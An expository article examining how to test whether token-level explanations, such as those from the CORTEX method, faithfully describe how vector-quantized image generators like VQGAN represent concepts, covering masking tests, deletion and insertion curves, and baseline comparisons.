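# Testing whether token explanations of vector-quantized image generators are faithful

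## How the generator works and what a token explanation claims

A vector-quantized image generator uses neural networks to compose images from learned visual parts, which are stored as vectors in a fixed list called the codebook. It fills a small grid with vectors from the codebook, and another network turns the grid into pixels. OpenAI's first DALL-E works this way, as do many later systems that generate images from a class label or a written prompt.

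Because the parts are countable, we can ask which of them make a picture a picture of a goldfinch, for example. A token explanation is a ranking or a set of the parts that supposedly matter for the concept. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CORTEX, a method that produces such explanations. Nobody has a list of right answers to check them against. Whether they can still be tested depends on what the generator does and on exactly what the explanation claims about it.

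### Codebook, decoder and predictor

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the learned codebook in a model called VQ-VAE. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) developed it into VQGAN in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. The numbers below are for their largest class-conditional VQGAN model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfinch.

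Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder network $E$ compresses a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, each with 256 dimensions. (The grid also happens to have 256 positions, which invites confusion.) Each vector $\hat z_{ij}$ then gives way to the nearest of the 16,384 vectors in the codebook $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$(z_{\mathbf{q}})_{ij} = \arg\min_{z_k \in \mathcal{Z}} \lVert \hat z_{ij} - z_k \rVert$$

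The entries $z_k$ are the codes. A token is the code at one position in an image's grid, and the whole grid is the token map. Each token can be written as the index of its code, so the photograph is reduced to 256 whole numbers between 0 and 16,383. At 14 bits each, these take up 448 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for the raw colour values.

A decoder network $G$ rebuilds the picture from $z_{\mathbf{q}}$ alone, $\hat x = G(z_{\mathbf{q}})$. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and codebook together until the rebuilt picture resembles the original. Another network learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce crisp texture. After this stage, the codebook and decoder are fixed.

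Each token mainly affects its own patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and people who draw boxes around "important tokens" rely on this, but the decoder's architecture does not guarantee it. The decoder consists mostly of convolutions, which blend neighbouring positions. It also has an attention layer at the 16 by 16 resolution, where every position can mix with every other, so a change to one token can alter pixels anywhere in the image.

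The second stage trains the predictor. This is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and here it has 48 layers and 1.4 billion parameters. It learns which codes tend to follow which, given a class label $c$. With the token map written out as a sequence of indices $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the probability of a whole map is

$$p(s \mid c) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, c)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for all the indices before position $i$. To draw a new goldfinch, a user supplies the label, the predictor samples 256 codes, and the decoder turns them into pixels. The encoder plays no part in this. The decoder never receives the label either, so whatever the word "goldfinch" contributes to the picture has to pass through the choice of codes. That bottleneck is what makes token explanations a sensible idea in the first place.

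Esser and colleagues note that this model uses only 973 of its 16,384 codes, about 6 per cent. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) describes a variant that uses 99 per cent of its 100,000 codes, so such low use is not inherent in the design.

### Three ways of filling the grid

VQGAN's transformer predicts one token at a time, row by row from the top left. An image has no reading direction, so any order could be used, but the order affects how well the model predicts. Esser and colleagues trained the same transformer on six orders, with the same starting weights and the same amount of computation. Row by row gave the lowest loss on held-out images (4.767), and an order that begins with a coarse subsample of the grid gave the highest (5.015).

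The order in which the model generates tokens determines which tokens can influence which. In a row-by-row model with 256 tokens, the top-left token conditions the 255 choices after it, while the bottom-right token comes last and conditions none. So part of a token's influence comes from its position in the order, regardless of what it depicts.

*MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) predicts tokens in parallel instead of one at a time in a fixed order. It starts with an empty grid and proposes a code for every position at once. It keeps the proposals with the highest probability, blanks out the rest, and proposes again using the kept tokens as context. In the paper's illustration, the first pass keeps a single token, later passes keep many more, and the grid is full after 8 passes instead of 256. Each prediction can use context from any direction, and the order in which positions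 are filled differs from image to image. A token's influence therefore can't be inferred from its position in the grid, and one would have to record the pass in which it was kept.

The third approach goes from coarse to fine. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, objected that the row-by-row factorization assumes dependence in one direction only, while the encoder produces tokens that correlate in both. A model of that kind cannot, for instance, fill in the top of a picture from the bottom. Their own model, VAR, predicts a whole token map in one step, starting with a map of a single token and moving to larger maps:

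$$p(r_1, \dots, r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

Each $r_k$ is a complete map at scale $k$, and all its tokens come out in parallel. For a 256 by 256 image the number of scales is typically about 10, according to *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025). Before decoding, the model looks up the codes of every scale in one shared codebook of 4,096 entries, enlarges each map to full size, passes it through a small convolution $\phi_k$ and adds up the results:

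$$\hat f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\big(\text{enlarge}(\text{lookup}(\mathcal{Z}, r_k))\big)$$

This complicates the idea of "the token at the bird's head", because several tokens from several scales contribute to that spot. The same code also has a different effect at each scale, from changing the whole picture at the coarsest to adjusting a small area at the finest. *MVAR* (2025), a follow-up to VAR, found that each scale depends mainly on the one just before it, so a coarse token probably influences fine detail mostly through the scales in between.

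### A token in one picture, a code in all of them

Published work often uses "token" both for a codebook entry and for that entry's appearance in a particular image, but the two support very different claims. "The token in row 4, column 9 of this image matters for the goldfinch" is about a single appearance, and someone can test it by changing that token in that image. "Code 1187 matters for goldfinches" is about every image that contains the code, whatever its position and neighbours, and it relies on the code doing much the same thing each time.

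One reason to doubt this is that a code's visible effect can depend on its surroundings, because the encoder aggregates context from the whole photograph before assigning codes and the decoder mixes positions before producing the image. The ImageNet VQGAN also uses only 973 codes for 1,000 classes, so there cannot be a separate code for every class. Most codes presumably serve many concepts, and what distinguishes a goldfinch must lie largely in how codes are combined and arranged. Codes may also be interchangeable, in which case one looks unimportant only because a similar one can replace it.

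CORTEX produces explanations of both kinds. For a single image, it lists the highest-scoring tokens. For a concept such as "goldfinch", it pools those lists over many images and keeps the codes that recur most often, without their positions. A separate procedure searches the codebook for the combination of codes that best evokes the concept. Because this search covers all 16,384 codes, it could select one that the generator never used to draw a goldfinch. If the generator is the one Esser and colleagues describe, as its dimensions suggest, 15,411 of the codes are not in use.

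### Five things an explanation could be faithful to

Even the claim that one token matters in one image is ambiguous unless we specify what the token matters to. There are at least five possibilities.

| Target of the claim | Question about a picture of a goldfinch |
|---|---|
| Recognizable content | Without which tokens would a viewer, or an image classifier, no longer recognize the bird? |
| Decoder | Which tokens give rise to the bird's pixels? |
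| Predictor | Which tokens did the label bring into the grid, and which of those steered later choices? |
| Codebook | Which codes stand for parts of goldfinches wherever they appear? |
| Auxiliary classifier | From which tokens does a separately trained classifier infer the label? |

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a row-by-row generator almost always draws goldfinches on thistles, and draws thistles for hardly any other class. One of its goldfinch pictures has a yellow bird in the middle, a thistle head below it, and blurred green above.

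A viewer recognizes the goldfinch by its black and yellow markings, whatever the background, so the tokens that matter for recognizable content are a handful on the body. A classifier trained on this generator's pictures can do nearly as well by detecting thistles, so the thistle tokens may rank highest for it. For the predictor, the most consequential token may be a patch of green blur in the top row, far from the bird, because the label made that code likely and every later choice depended on it. The decoder does not receive the label, and the tokens that matter to its output are those on the body plus any background token that changes the colour of the plumage through the attention layer. In the codebook, the code used for the yellow breast might appear just as often in pictures of lemons and taxis, in which case the token would matter to this picture but the code would have no special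 tie to goldfinches.

All five lists are valid, but it is easy to obtain one and mistakenly present it as another. Yang and colleagues aim to characterize "how the VQGM [vector-quantized generative model] represents the concept in its generative process", which sounds like a claim about the predictor, the codebook or both. However, their importance scores come from the gradients of the extractor, a classifier that they trained on the generator's finished token maps and that the generator never uses to produce an image. If the extractor relies on thistles to recognize a goldfinch, the scores will correctly mark the thistle tokens as important to the extractor, but it takes a further argument to show that the generator represents a goldfinch that way. Yang and colleagues reject simple frequency counts because they pick up background tokens. An extractor removes background that many classes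 share, but background that helps identify a particular class can remain.

By contrast, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, make a claim that is clearly about the predictor, and their explanation identifies places in the computation rather than codes. They measure how strongly each position draws on the words for a concept such as "The Batman", at every layer and scale of a coarse-to-fine model. They then replace the text input at the top-ranked places with that of a neutral prompt about "a person" and check whether Batman disappears from the picture.

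### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms usually used for these problems come from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. People often confuse the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst kind. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

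They also use a thought experiment to argue against judging explanations by their usefulness. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones signal a correct answer, but the highlights would contain no information about how the model decided.

Measurements also show a gap between faithfulness and plausibility. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared eight attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its importance, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To measure faithfulness, they gave a multilingual model the same sentence pair in two languages and checked whether corresponding words received similar scores. The average correlation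 ranged from almost zero for some variants to 0.72 for the best, and the most faithful method was not the one that agreed best with human highlighting. The ranking of methods need not carry over to images, since the study tested language models, but the warning against judging faithfulness by plausibility does, because token explanations of pictures very easily seem plausible. A red box around a bird's eye would look just as convincing if the generator had determined the species some other way.

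Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature, and identified three assumptions that existing tests rely on.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. For CORTEX the limiting case is a single generator and two extractors: if these yield different tokens, the two lists cannot both be *the* account of the generator.
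- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical token maps for "goldfinch" should then receive nearly identical explanations.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Every ranking of tokens leans on this, and so does every test that removes the top of the ranking and watches for a change.

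Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the third assumption. It seems especially doubtful for images, because neighbouring tokens jointly form a beak or a wing, and the decoder blends them.

They also propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks, or regions of the input, rather than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation is an approximation that drops information by design, so any method's explanations will depart from the model on some input, and finding such a counterexample teaches us little. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, agree and look for methods that are faithful enough for a given kind of model. On this view, a token explanation might work well for goldfinches, poorly for "doctor", and not at all for a class that the generator draws badly.

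### Why there is no answer key

Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree still requires a standard to measure explanations against, and human annotators cannot supply one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to mark the right tokens, they would not need the explanation. Annotators would instead mark the tokens that *ought* to matter, so comparing an explanation with their labels would measure its plausibility. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore hold that datasets for testing faithfulness should contain no human labels of importance.

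All the model's weights are available, so anyone can change a token and compute exactly what follows. The weights alone still don't settle how important a token is, because importance is a summary of many possible comparisons, and somebody has to choose which ones to make.

Saying that a token matters means that something would differ without it. A grid position cannot be empty at the decoder's input, so the tester has to put another code or an artificial vector there. A 16 by 16 grid with 16,384 codes allows 4,194,048 single-code replacements, and one that looks harmless may have a different effect from one that looks jarring. The tester must then decide whether to keep the remaining tokens fixed, which tests the decoder, or let the predictor redraw the later ones, which tests the whole process. Because the predictor samples at random, redrawing produces a range of pictures. Finally, the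 tester must choose how to measure the difference, such as by pixels, a judge's score or the predictor's probabilities.

Even if everyone agreed on all of the above, a token's importance would still depend on how it is measured, because tokens act together. Suppose that a classifier recognizes the goldfinch from either of two tokens, one on the head and one on the wing. Removing either token alone leaves the score unchanged, so both have zero importance when measured by removal. Adding either one to a grid that has neither raises the score to its maximum, so both have full importance when measured by addition. Both results are exact and follow from complete knowledge of the same function. With 256 tokens there are $2^{256}$ possible subsets, and different rules for averaging over them give different rankings.

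Testers also have trouble separating the model from its explanation, a difficulty that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh consider central. When an explanation of a goldfinch picture highlights the thistle, testers can't tell from the highlighting alone whether the method failed or correctly showed that the generator has learned thistles as part of "goldfinch".

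## Masking the tokens that an explanation ranks highest

A masking test covers the parts of a picture that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far a classifier's score for the concept falls. If covering the thistle in a picture of a goldfinch barely changes the "goldfinch" score, but covering the bird's head lowers it sharply, the classifier relies on the head. Yang and colleagues tested CORTEX in this way. The meaning of their result depends partly on where the ranking comes from.

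### How CORTEX ranks the tokens in a picture

CORTEX trains an extractor to predict a picture's label from its tokens, the reverse of what the generator does. Yang and colleagues used VQGAN to generate one million training pictures, 1,000 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, plus 300,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. For each picture they kept the requested label and the array $E$ of codebook vectors that the decoder received. The extractor takes $E$ as input and outputs a probability for every class.

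They trained three extractors. The convolutional one gave the requested class the highest probability for 53.07 per cent of pictures, the residual network (a convolutional design with shortcut connections between layers) for 51.43 per cent, and the transformer for 48.71 per cent. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The generator probably causes part of the shortfall, because it sometimes produces a poor example of the requested class. The four ordinary image classifiers used as judges named the requested class for only 55.6 to 59.0 per cent of the unmasked test pictures.

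Yang and colleagues justify the extractor with the information bottleneck principle, the idea that a good summary of an input keeps whatever predicts the label and discards the rest. They argue that a classifier has to do this to predict well, so an extractor should separate a dog from the sky and terrain around it. But they trained the extractors with the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class but doesn't penalize keeping other information.

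To score the tokens of a picture for a concept $y$, CORTEX computes the gradient of the extractor's probability $f_y$, which is the rate at which the probability changes as each number in $E$ changes. Gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs, so CORTEX adds random noise to $E$, computes the gradient, repeats this $N$ times and takes the average:

$$S_y = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \nabla_E f_y(E + \epsilon_l), \qquad \epsilon_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

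The noise level $\sigma$ is a fixed fraction of the range between the largest and smallest numbers in $E$. Yang and colleagues report neither that fraction nor $N$. The result $S_y$ has 256 values at each position, one per channel, and the token importance score is the largest of them in absolute terms:

$$\text{TIS}(p, y) = \max_{1 \le k \le 256} \lvert S_y(k, p) \rvert$$

Suppose the averaged gradient at one position is 0.02 in one channel, −0.07 in another and close to zero in the remaining 254. The token there scores 0.07. The explanation of the picture consists of the $n$ tokens with the highest scores.

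This score measures sensitivity rather than support, so a token that makes the picture look less like a goldfinch can also have a steep gradient. The gradient also describes tiny changes to a vector, most of which don't lead to another code in the codebook, whereas covering a patch is a large change. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the token will hurt recognition, even for the extractor, so the effect of removal has to be measured.

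### Covering the top patches

For each test picture, Yang and colleagues covered the patches of pixels matching the 5 highest-scoring tokens, then the top 10, and so on in steps of 5 up to 50. Each time, they recorded the probability that a judge gave to the requested class. Fifty patches of 16 by 16 pixels make up 19.5 per cent of the picture. As a control, they covered equally many patches at random positions in the same picture.

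Their plan lists four judges: two residual networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. For this test they describe results from the two vision transformers only. The probability fell more steeply with CORTEX's tokens than with random ones. The results appear as a graph without a table of values, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with later work. (A companion test of codes pooled over many pictures does come with a table covering all four judges.)

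The paper also omits the fill used for the covered patches. Common fills are black, mid-grey, the picture's average colour and a blurred copy, and a judge can respond differently to each. For example, a black square in a pale sky introduces hard edges that a blur would not. Yang and colleagues released their code, and anyone repeating the test would have to get the fill from there. The random control also uses covered patches, which partly reduces this concern, although the damage may depend on where the patches are.

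Tokens from the convolutional and residual extractors produced similar curves, from which Yang and colleagues infer that the two networks attend to similar tokens. This inference is weak because one extractor could rank the head first and the other the wing, and covering either might lower the judge's probability by the same amount. Comparing the two lists directly would show whether the tokens are similar.

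Masking the transformer's highest-ranked tokens did less damage. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its weaker classification, but its accuracy is only 2.7 percentage points below the residual network's. Another possible cause is that the transformer, if their appendix is read literally, divides $E$ into 256 channels, each spanning the whole grid, instead of into 256 positions. Such a network would handle location very differently from the other two, and the score has to identify the right locations.

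Besides the curves, Yang and colleagues show pictures in which a red box marks a high-scoring token. The boxes fall on eyes, necks, the red crown of a black grouse, and candle flames. In the appendix, every box in a row marks the same code, which is some evidence that certain codes recur on the same part of an object. The pictures provide little evidence of faithfulness, however. Each shows only one token from the top-ranked set, so a reader can't see where the others fell. The boxes are persuasive because people also recognize a grouse by its crown, which is a reason to call the explanation plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

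### Deletion and insertion curves

CORTEX's masking test corresponds to the first part of a deletion curve. To draw the full curve, a tester ranks all the parts of an input, removes them from highest to lowest, and plots the model's score after each step. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early.

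The area under each curve condenses it to a single number. With $K$ equal steps and scores $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_K$, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k-1} + r_k}{2}$$

Low is good for deletion and high is good for insertion. Here is an example with five points and invented probabilities for "goldfinch":

| Share of patches removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
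|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, explanation's order | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.425 |
| Insertion, explanation's order | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.588 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.425 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0), where the first and last scores count half.

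The two random rows mirror each other because restoring a random quarter of the patches leaves a random three-quarters removed, as random deletion does at its third step. If both tests use the same fill, a random order therefore has the same expected area for deletion and insertion. A ranking whose two areas are nearly equal does about as well on this pair of measures as a random order.

The area under a deletion curve also doesn't show the curve's shape. A curve of 0.80, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.00 has the same area as the first row of the table, even though its ranking places much more of the important evidence in the first quarter. For a short list of tokens, the beginning of the curve matters most, and CORTEX's test covers only that part because it stops at 50 of 256 patches.

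These curves remain standard for token attribution. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them because they also had no known correct explanations to check against. They compared their own method with seven others on six visual reasoning benchmarks, explaining models that answer questions about images in text. They removed up to 20 groups of tokens in turn, replacing image regions with a blurred version, and tracked the probability the model assigned to its original answer. When they ranked image and text tokens together, their method had on average a 7.1 per cent larger insertion area and an 18.0 per cent smaller deletion area than the best competitor.

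*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reports both areas for models that describe images. For captions written by LLaVA-1.5, an older attribution method, LLaVA-CAM, had an insertion area of 0.530 and a deletion area of 0.532. A random order would also give roughly equal areas if both tests used the same fill. The paper's own method, EAGLE, had an insertion area of 0.597 and a deletion area of 0.455.

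EAGLE had an advantage, however, because it searches for a ranking that does well on the same test used to evaluate it. It adds one region at a time, choosing the region that most increases the sum of two quantities: the output's probability when the model is given only the chosen regions, and one minus the output's probability when those regions are removed. Totalled over the whole ranking, these quantities are the insertion area and one minus the deletion area. CORTEX did not have this advantage, because it fixed its rankings without using any of the judges. EAGLE's search is also slow, taking 258 seconds per example against 15 for LLaVA-CAM.

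Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, also describe deletion and masking as the usual way to evaluate attribution, although their main comparison reports other scores. They remove image tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, so they don't need to put anything in the tokens' place.

All three studies explain a model that reads an image, and they measure the drop in that same model's output. If removing a region makes the model's own answer less likely, the model was using something in that region, provided the removal itself did no other harm. Yuan and colleagues define a faithful ranking as one whose top tokens make the likelihood drop faster. CORTEX's test instead uses scores from the extractor and a drop measured by a judge to support a claim about the generator. Yang and colleagues report no deletion curve for the extractor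 itself, which would have been the closest equivalent to the other studies' tests.

### From a worse score to a claim about the generator

In discussing the masking results, Yang and colleagues conclude that CORTEX's tokens "capture the most discriminative features for each target concept". In their lay summary, they describe a larger aim, to find out "what parts of the model are actually responsible for shaping the result". Getting from the measurement to the larger claim requires roughly the following steps.

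1. Covering the top-ranked patches lowers a judge's probability for "goldfinch" more than covering as many random ones.
2. It does so because the judge loses information about the goldfinch.
3. That information came from the tokens at the covered positions.
4. Whatever a judge needs to tell a goldfinch from 999 other classes is what a picture needs in order to show a goldfinch.
5. The generator relied on those tokens, more than on the rest, to turn the label into a picture.

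The measurement is sound within its limits, partly because the judges are separate from the extractor. They have different architectures and take pixels as input, while the extractor takes codebook vectors. If the extractor had ranked tokens by some quirk of the vectors that isn't visible in the image, covering the corresponding patches would have hurt the judges' performance no more than covering random ones. Performance fell more steeply, so such quirks are unlikely to explain the rankings in general.

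Using generated pictures also helps because Yang and colleagues know the exact token map behind each one, whereas a photograph would first have to go through the encoder. The extractor also sees the same kind of token map in testing as in training, so a mismatch between the two can't explain a bad ranking. The judges, however, were trained on photographs and have to classify generated pictures with holes in them. Some of the drop could come from the strangeness of those pictures, which separate tests examine.

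Tracing the lost information to particular tokens is harder than the red boxes suggest. Because the decoder blends positions, a covered patch also hides part of what the surrounding tokens contributed, and anything its own token contributed elsewhere stays visible. More importantly, the test masks the image after the decoder has finished, so the predictor and decoder still use all the original tokens. The result is therefore evidence about where a finished picture contains recognizable features.

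Whether such evidence can support a claim about the generator depends on what "relied on" means. The decoder uses all 256 tokens of every picture, so in that sense the claim would be trivial. A more useful reading is that the label led the predictor to choose these tokens. On that reading there is a genuine link between the classifier and the generator. Take a row-by-row predictor and an ideal extractor, one that has learned perfectly from endless pictures with every class equally common. By Bayes' rule, the odds it gives to class $c$ over class $c'$ for a token map $s$ are

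$$\log \frac{p(c \mid s)}{p(c' \mid s)} = \sum_i \log \frac{p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, c)}{p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, c')}$$

Every term on the right comes from the predictor. A token is evidence for "goldfinch" exactly to the extent that the label "goldfinch" makes it more likely than the other label does, given the tokens before it. If the label had no influence on the choice of tokens, no extractor could beat guessing. The extractor's accuracy is 53.07 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for guessing, so the label's influence is strong and the extractor has learned much of it.

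The link doesn't hold for single tokens. Neither CORTEX's gradients nor covering patches computes the terms of this sum. The terms also depend on the order of generation. After the first few tokens of a black and yellow wing, the predictor may continue the wing in much the same way under any label, so the later tokens add almost nothing to the sum. A judge of the finished picture may still find those later tokens as informative as the earlier ones. Even with exact terms, the sum leaves out whatever two classes have in common, because it compares one class with another.

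### A bird's eye and the water behind a duck

Any convincing side view of a goldfinch needs an eye, but many of ImageNet's classes are birds, and most birds have a small dark eye. If the predictor gives the code at the eye's position a probability of 0.30 under both "goldfinch" and the label of another finch, the code's term in the sum is $\log 1 = 0$. If the comparison label is "teapot", under which the code might have a probability of 0.001, the term is $\log 300$, or about 5.7. The "goldfinch" label mattered a great deal to the choice of that token, but only by specifying a bird.

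A masking test can almost entirely miss a token that supports many similar classes. Suppose a judge gives 0.90 to "goldfinch", 0.09 to all other birds together and 0.01 to everything else. Covering the eye makes each bird class half as likely relative to the non-birds, so the shares become 0.45, 0.045 and 0.01. After rescaling so that the shares add up to one, the goldfinch is still at 0.89. Suppose instead that covering the wing halves only the goldfinch's share. The shares become 0.45, 0.09 and 0.01, and the goldfinch drops to 0.82 after rescaling. Both masks halve the goldfinch's share before rescaling, but its final probability drops about nine times as much when the wing is covered. Using that drop to measure how much the generator needs each token would therefore suggest that the eye hardly matters.

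The extractor's gradients have the same bias. If $z_j$ is the raw score for class $j$ before the network converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$, then

$$\nabla p_y = p_y \Big( \nabla z_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \Big)$$

A token that raises every bird class's score equally barely changes the extractor's probabilities when nearly all of the probability is already on birds. It changes them more when the main alternative is a teapot. A token showing a bird's eye could therefore rank near the top in one picture and near the bottom in another, depending on which wrong classes remain likely.

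Some of Yang and colleagues' red boxes fall on eyes, which may look like a counterexample. Non-birds may still have been candidates in those pictures, or those species may have distinctive eyes. It is also possible that people credit the eye when the feathers around it mattered more. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is often larger than the eye and includes some of those feathers, and facial markings distinguish many species.

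The water behind a duck, like the thistle below the goldfinch, raises the opposite problem. If the generator usually puts ducks on water, a code for ripples might have a probability of 0.20 at some position under "duck" and 0.002 under "goldfinch". The term in the sum is $\log 100$, about 4.6, so the water tokens do follow from the label, but a user who wants the tokens that depict the animal would still consider it a mistake to include them.

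The masking test can't show which of these views is right, because its result depends on the judge. Suppose an explanation for a picture of a duck includes the water. If the judge relies on water to recognize ducks, covering the water lowers its score, which seems to confirm the explanation. With the same picture, generator and explanation, a judge that recognizes the duck from its head alone gives the same score as before, which seems to refute the explanation.

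Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. VQGAN and the judges, which assign ImageNet's classes, were all trained on ImageNet's photographs, and the extractor was trained on VQGAN's pictures. If most of the ducks in those photographs are on water, all of these networks may have learned to associate water with ducks. A high score from the extractor and a large drop from the judges would then have the same cause, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

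## Comparing against baselines and across pretrained models

A fall in a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how far the score would have fallen if the tester had covered other patches. The random patches in the single-picture test are a weak baseline, since almost any method that finds the bird should beat them. For the codes that CORTEX assigns to a whole class, Yang and colleagues used a stronger baseline, which picks the most common codes.

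### CORTEX against code frequency

For each class, CORTEX takes the 20 highest-scoring tokens from every training picture and keeps the 100 codes that occur most often among them. The frequency baseline keeps the 100 codes that occur most often among all the tokens in the class's pictures, without using the extractor. For each list, Yang and colleagues covered every patch in the test pictures whose token was on it. The table gives the fall in each judge's accuracy in percentage points, with the fall in the average probability of the class in brackets.

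| Judge (accuracy before masking) | Frequency | Transformer extractor | Residual extractor | Convolutional extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (55.6%) | 42.2 (0.356) | 42.4 (0.358) | 45.5 (0.382) | 45.4 (0.381) |
| ResNet50 (56.1%) | 41.9 (0.365) | 43.1 (0.374) | 46.8 (0.404) | 46.6 (0.403) |
| ViT-B/16 (59.0%) | 7.3 (0.090) | 7.0 (0.089) | 9.6 (0.113) | 9.5 (0.112) |
| ViT-B/32 (58.0%) | 33.2 (0.264) | 32.7 (0.260) | 36.0 (0.289) | 36.0 (0.289) |
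| Patches covered, on average | 64.2 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 42.2 |

With the convolutional and residual extractors, CORTEX does more damage than the frequency baseline on all four judges while covering about a third fewer patches. This is the paper's best quantitative evidence for CORTEX. The results with the transformer extractor are less convincing. CORTEX beats the baseline by 0.2 and 1.2 points on the ResNets and trails it by 0.3 and 0.5 points on the vision transformers, though it again covers fewer patches.

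The results depend far more on the judge than on the explanation method. With the same pictures and masks from the convolutional extractor, ResNet18's score drops by 45.4 points from 55.6, while ViT-B/16's drops by 9.5 from 59.0. Within a single row, no two methods differ by more than 4.9 points. ResNet18 can hardly recognize the class without CORTEX's codes, but ViT-B/16 mostly still can.

Some of this probably comes from how the masks line up with the judge's input. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares before processing it, and the number in its name is the side of a square in pixels. A ViT-B/16 square is the same size as one token's patch, so a mask can remove 42 squares and leave the others untouched. A ViT-B/32 square covers four of these patches. If 42 of the 256 positions were masked at random, about half of the larger squares would lose at least a quarter of their area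 (assuming the judge doesn't rescale the picture first). ViT-B/32 could therefore do worse even if it relies on the goldfinch's markings as much as ViT-B/16 does.

The table has no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of each fall any 42 patches would have caused.

It also tests codes rather than the tokens that CORTEX picked in each picture. Each picture contributes only 20 tokens to the pool, but the final list covers about 42 patches per test picture. On average, at least half of the covered patches would not have been in that picture's own top 20, and are included because the same code scored highly in other pictures. If the test still works, that is mild evidence that these codes do similar things in different pictures.

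Frequency also affects CORTEX's own list, because a common code has more chances to enter the pool. Suppose a code for green blur appears 200 times in the goldfinch pictures and reaches the top 20 in 60 of those appearances, while a code for the black wing bar appears 40 times and reaches the top 20 every time. The blur ranks higher because it enters the pool 60 times rather than 40, even though it reaches the top 20 in only 30 per cent of its appearances. Ranking codes by that percentage would avoid the problem, although rare codes would then need a minimum count.

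### Equal budgets and paired intervals

Comparing total falls in accuracy is unfair when one list covers 42 patches and another 64. Dividing by the number of patches doesn't fix this, because the later patches have less accuracy left to remove. For example, if two lists are equally good, each patch in either list might remove 4 per cent of the judge's remaining accuracy. From a starting accuracy of 55.6 per cent, the total fall would be 45.6 points after 42 patches and 51.5 points after 64. The longer list would look better in total, but the shorter one would look a third better per patch (1.09 points against 0.81).

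This problem doesn't affect the convolutional and residual extractors, because they cause a larger fall with fewer patches. The frequency baseline could only overtake them at an equal budget if its extra patches had made the fall smaller, which seems unlikely. For the transformer extractor on the vision transformers, the total fall is larger for frequency but the fall per patch is larger for CORTEX, so that comparison is undecided.

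To compare methods on equal numbers of covered patches, a tester could rank the codes instead of treating them as a set. In each picture, the tester covers the patches of each code in rank order and stops at exactly 10, 20 or 40 patches. If covering all of the last code's patches would exceed that number, the tester covers a random selection of them and averages the results over several draws. The number has to match in every picture because two methods could both average 42 patches while one covers 10 in some pictures and 120 in others.

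Each picture then has a result for both methods, which makes a paired comparison possible. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the judge fails on picture $i$ only under CORTEX's mask, −1 if it fails only under the baseline's, and 0 if the outcome is the same. The mean $\bar d$ is CORTEX's lead. If the outcomes differ for a share $q$ of the $N$ pictures, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{q - \bar d^{\,2}}{N}}$$

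For the transformer extractor on ViT-B/16, $\bar d$ is −0.29 points, a small advantage for frequency. If outcomes differ for 5 per cent of the 50,000 test pictures, the interval is ±0.20 points and the advantage would be real. If they differ for 20 per cent, the interval is ±0.39 points and the advantage could be chance. The published accuracies are compatible with both rates.

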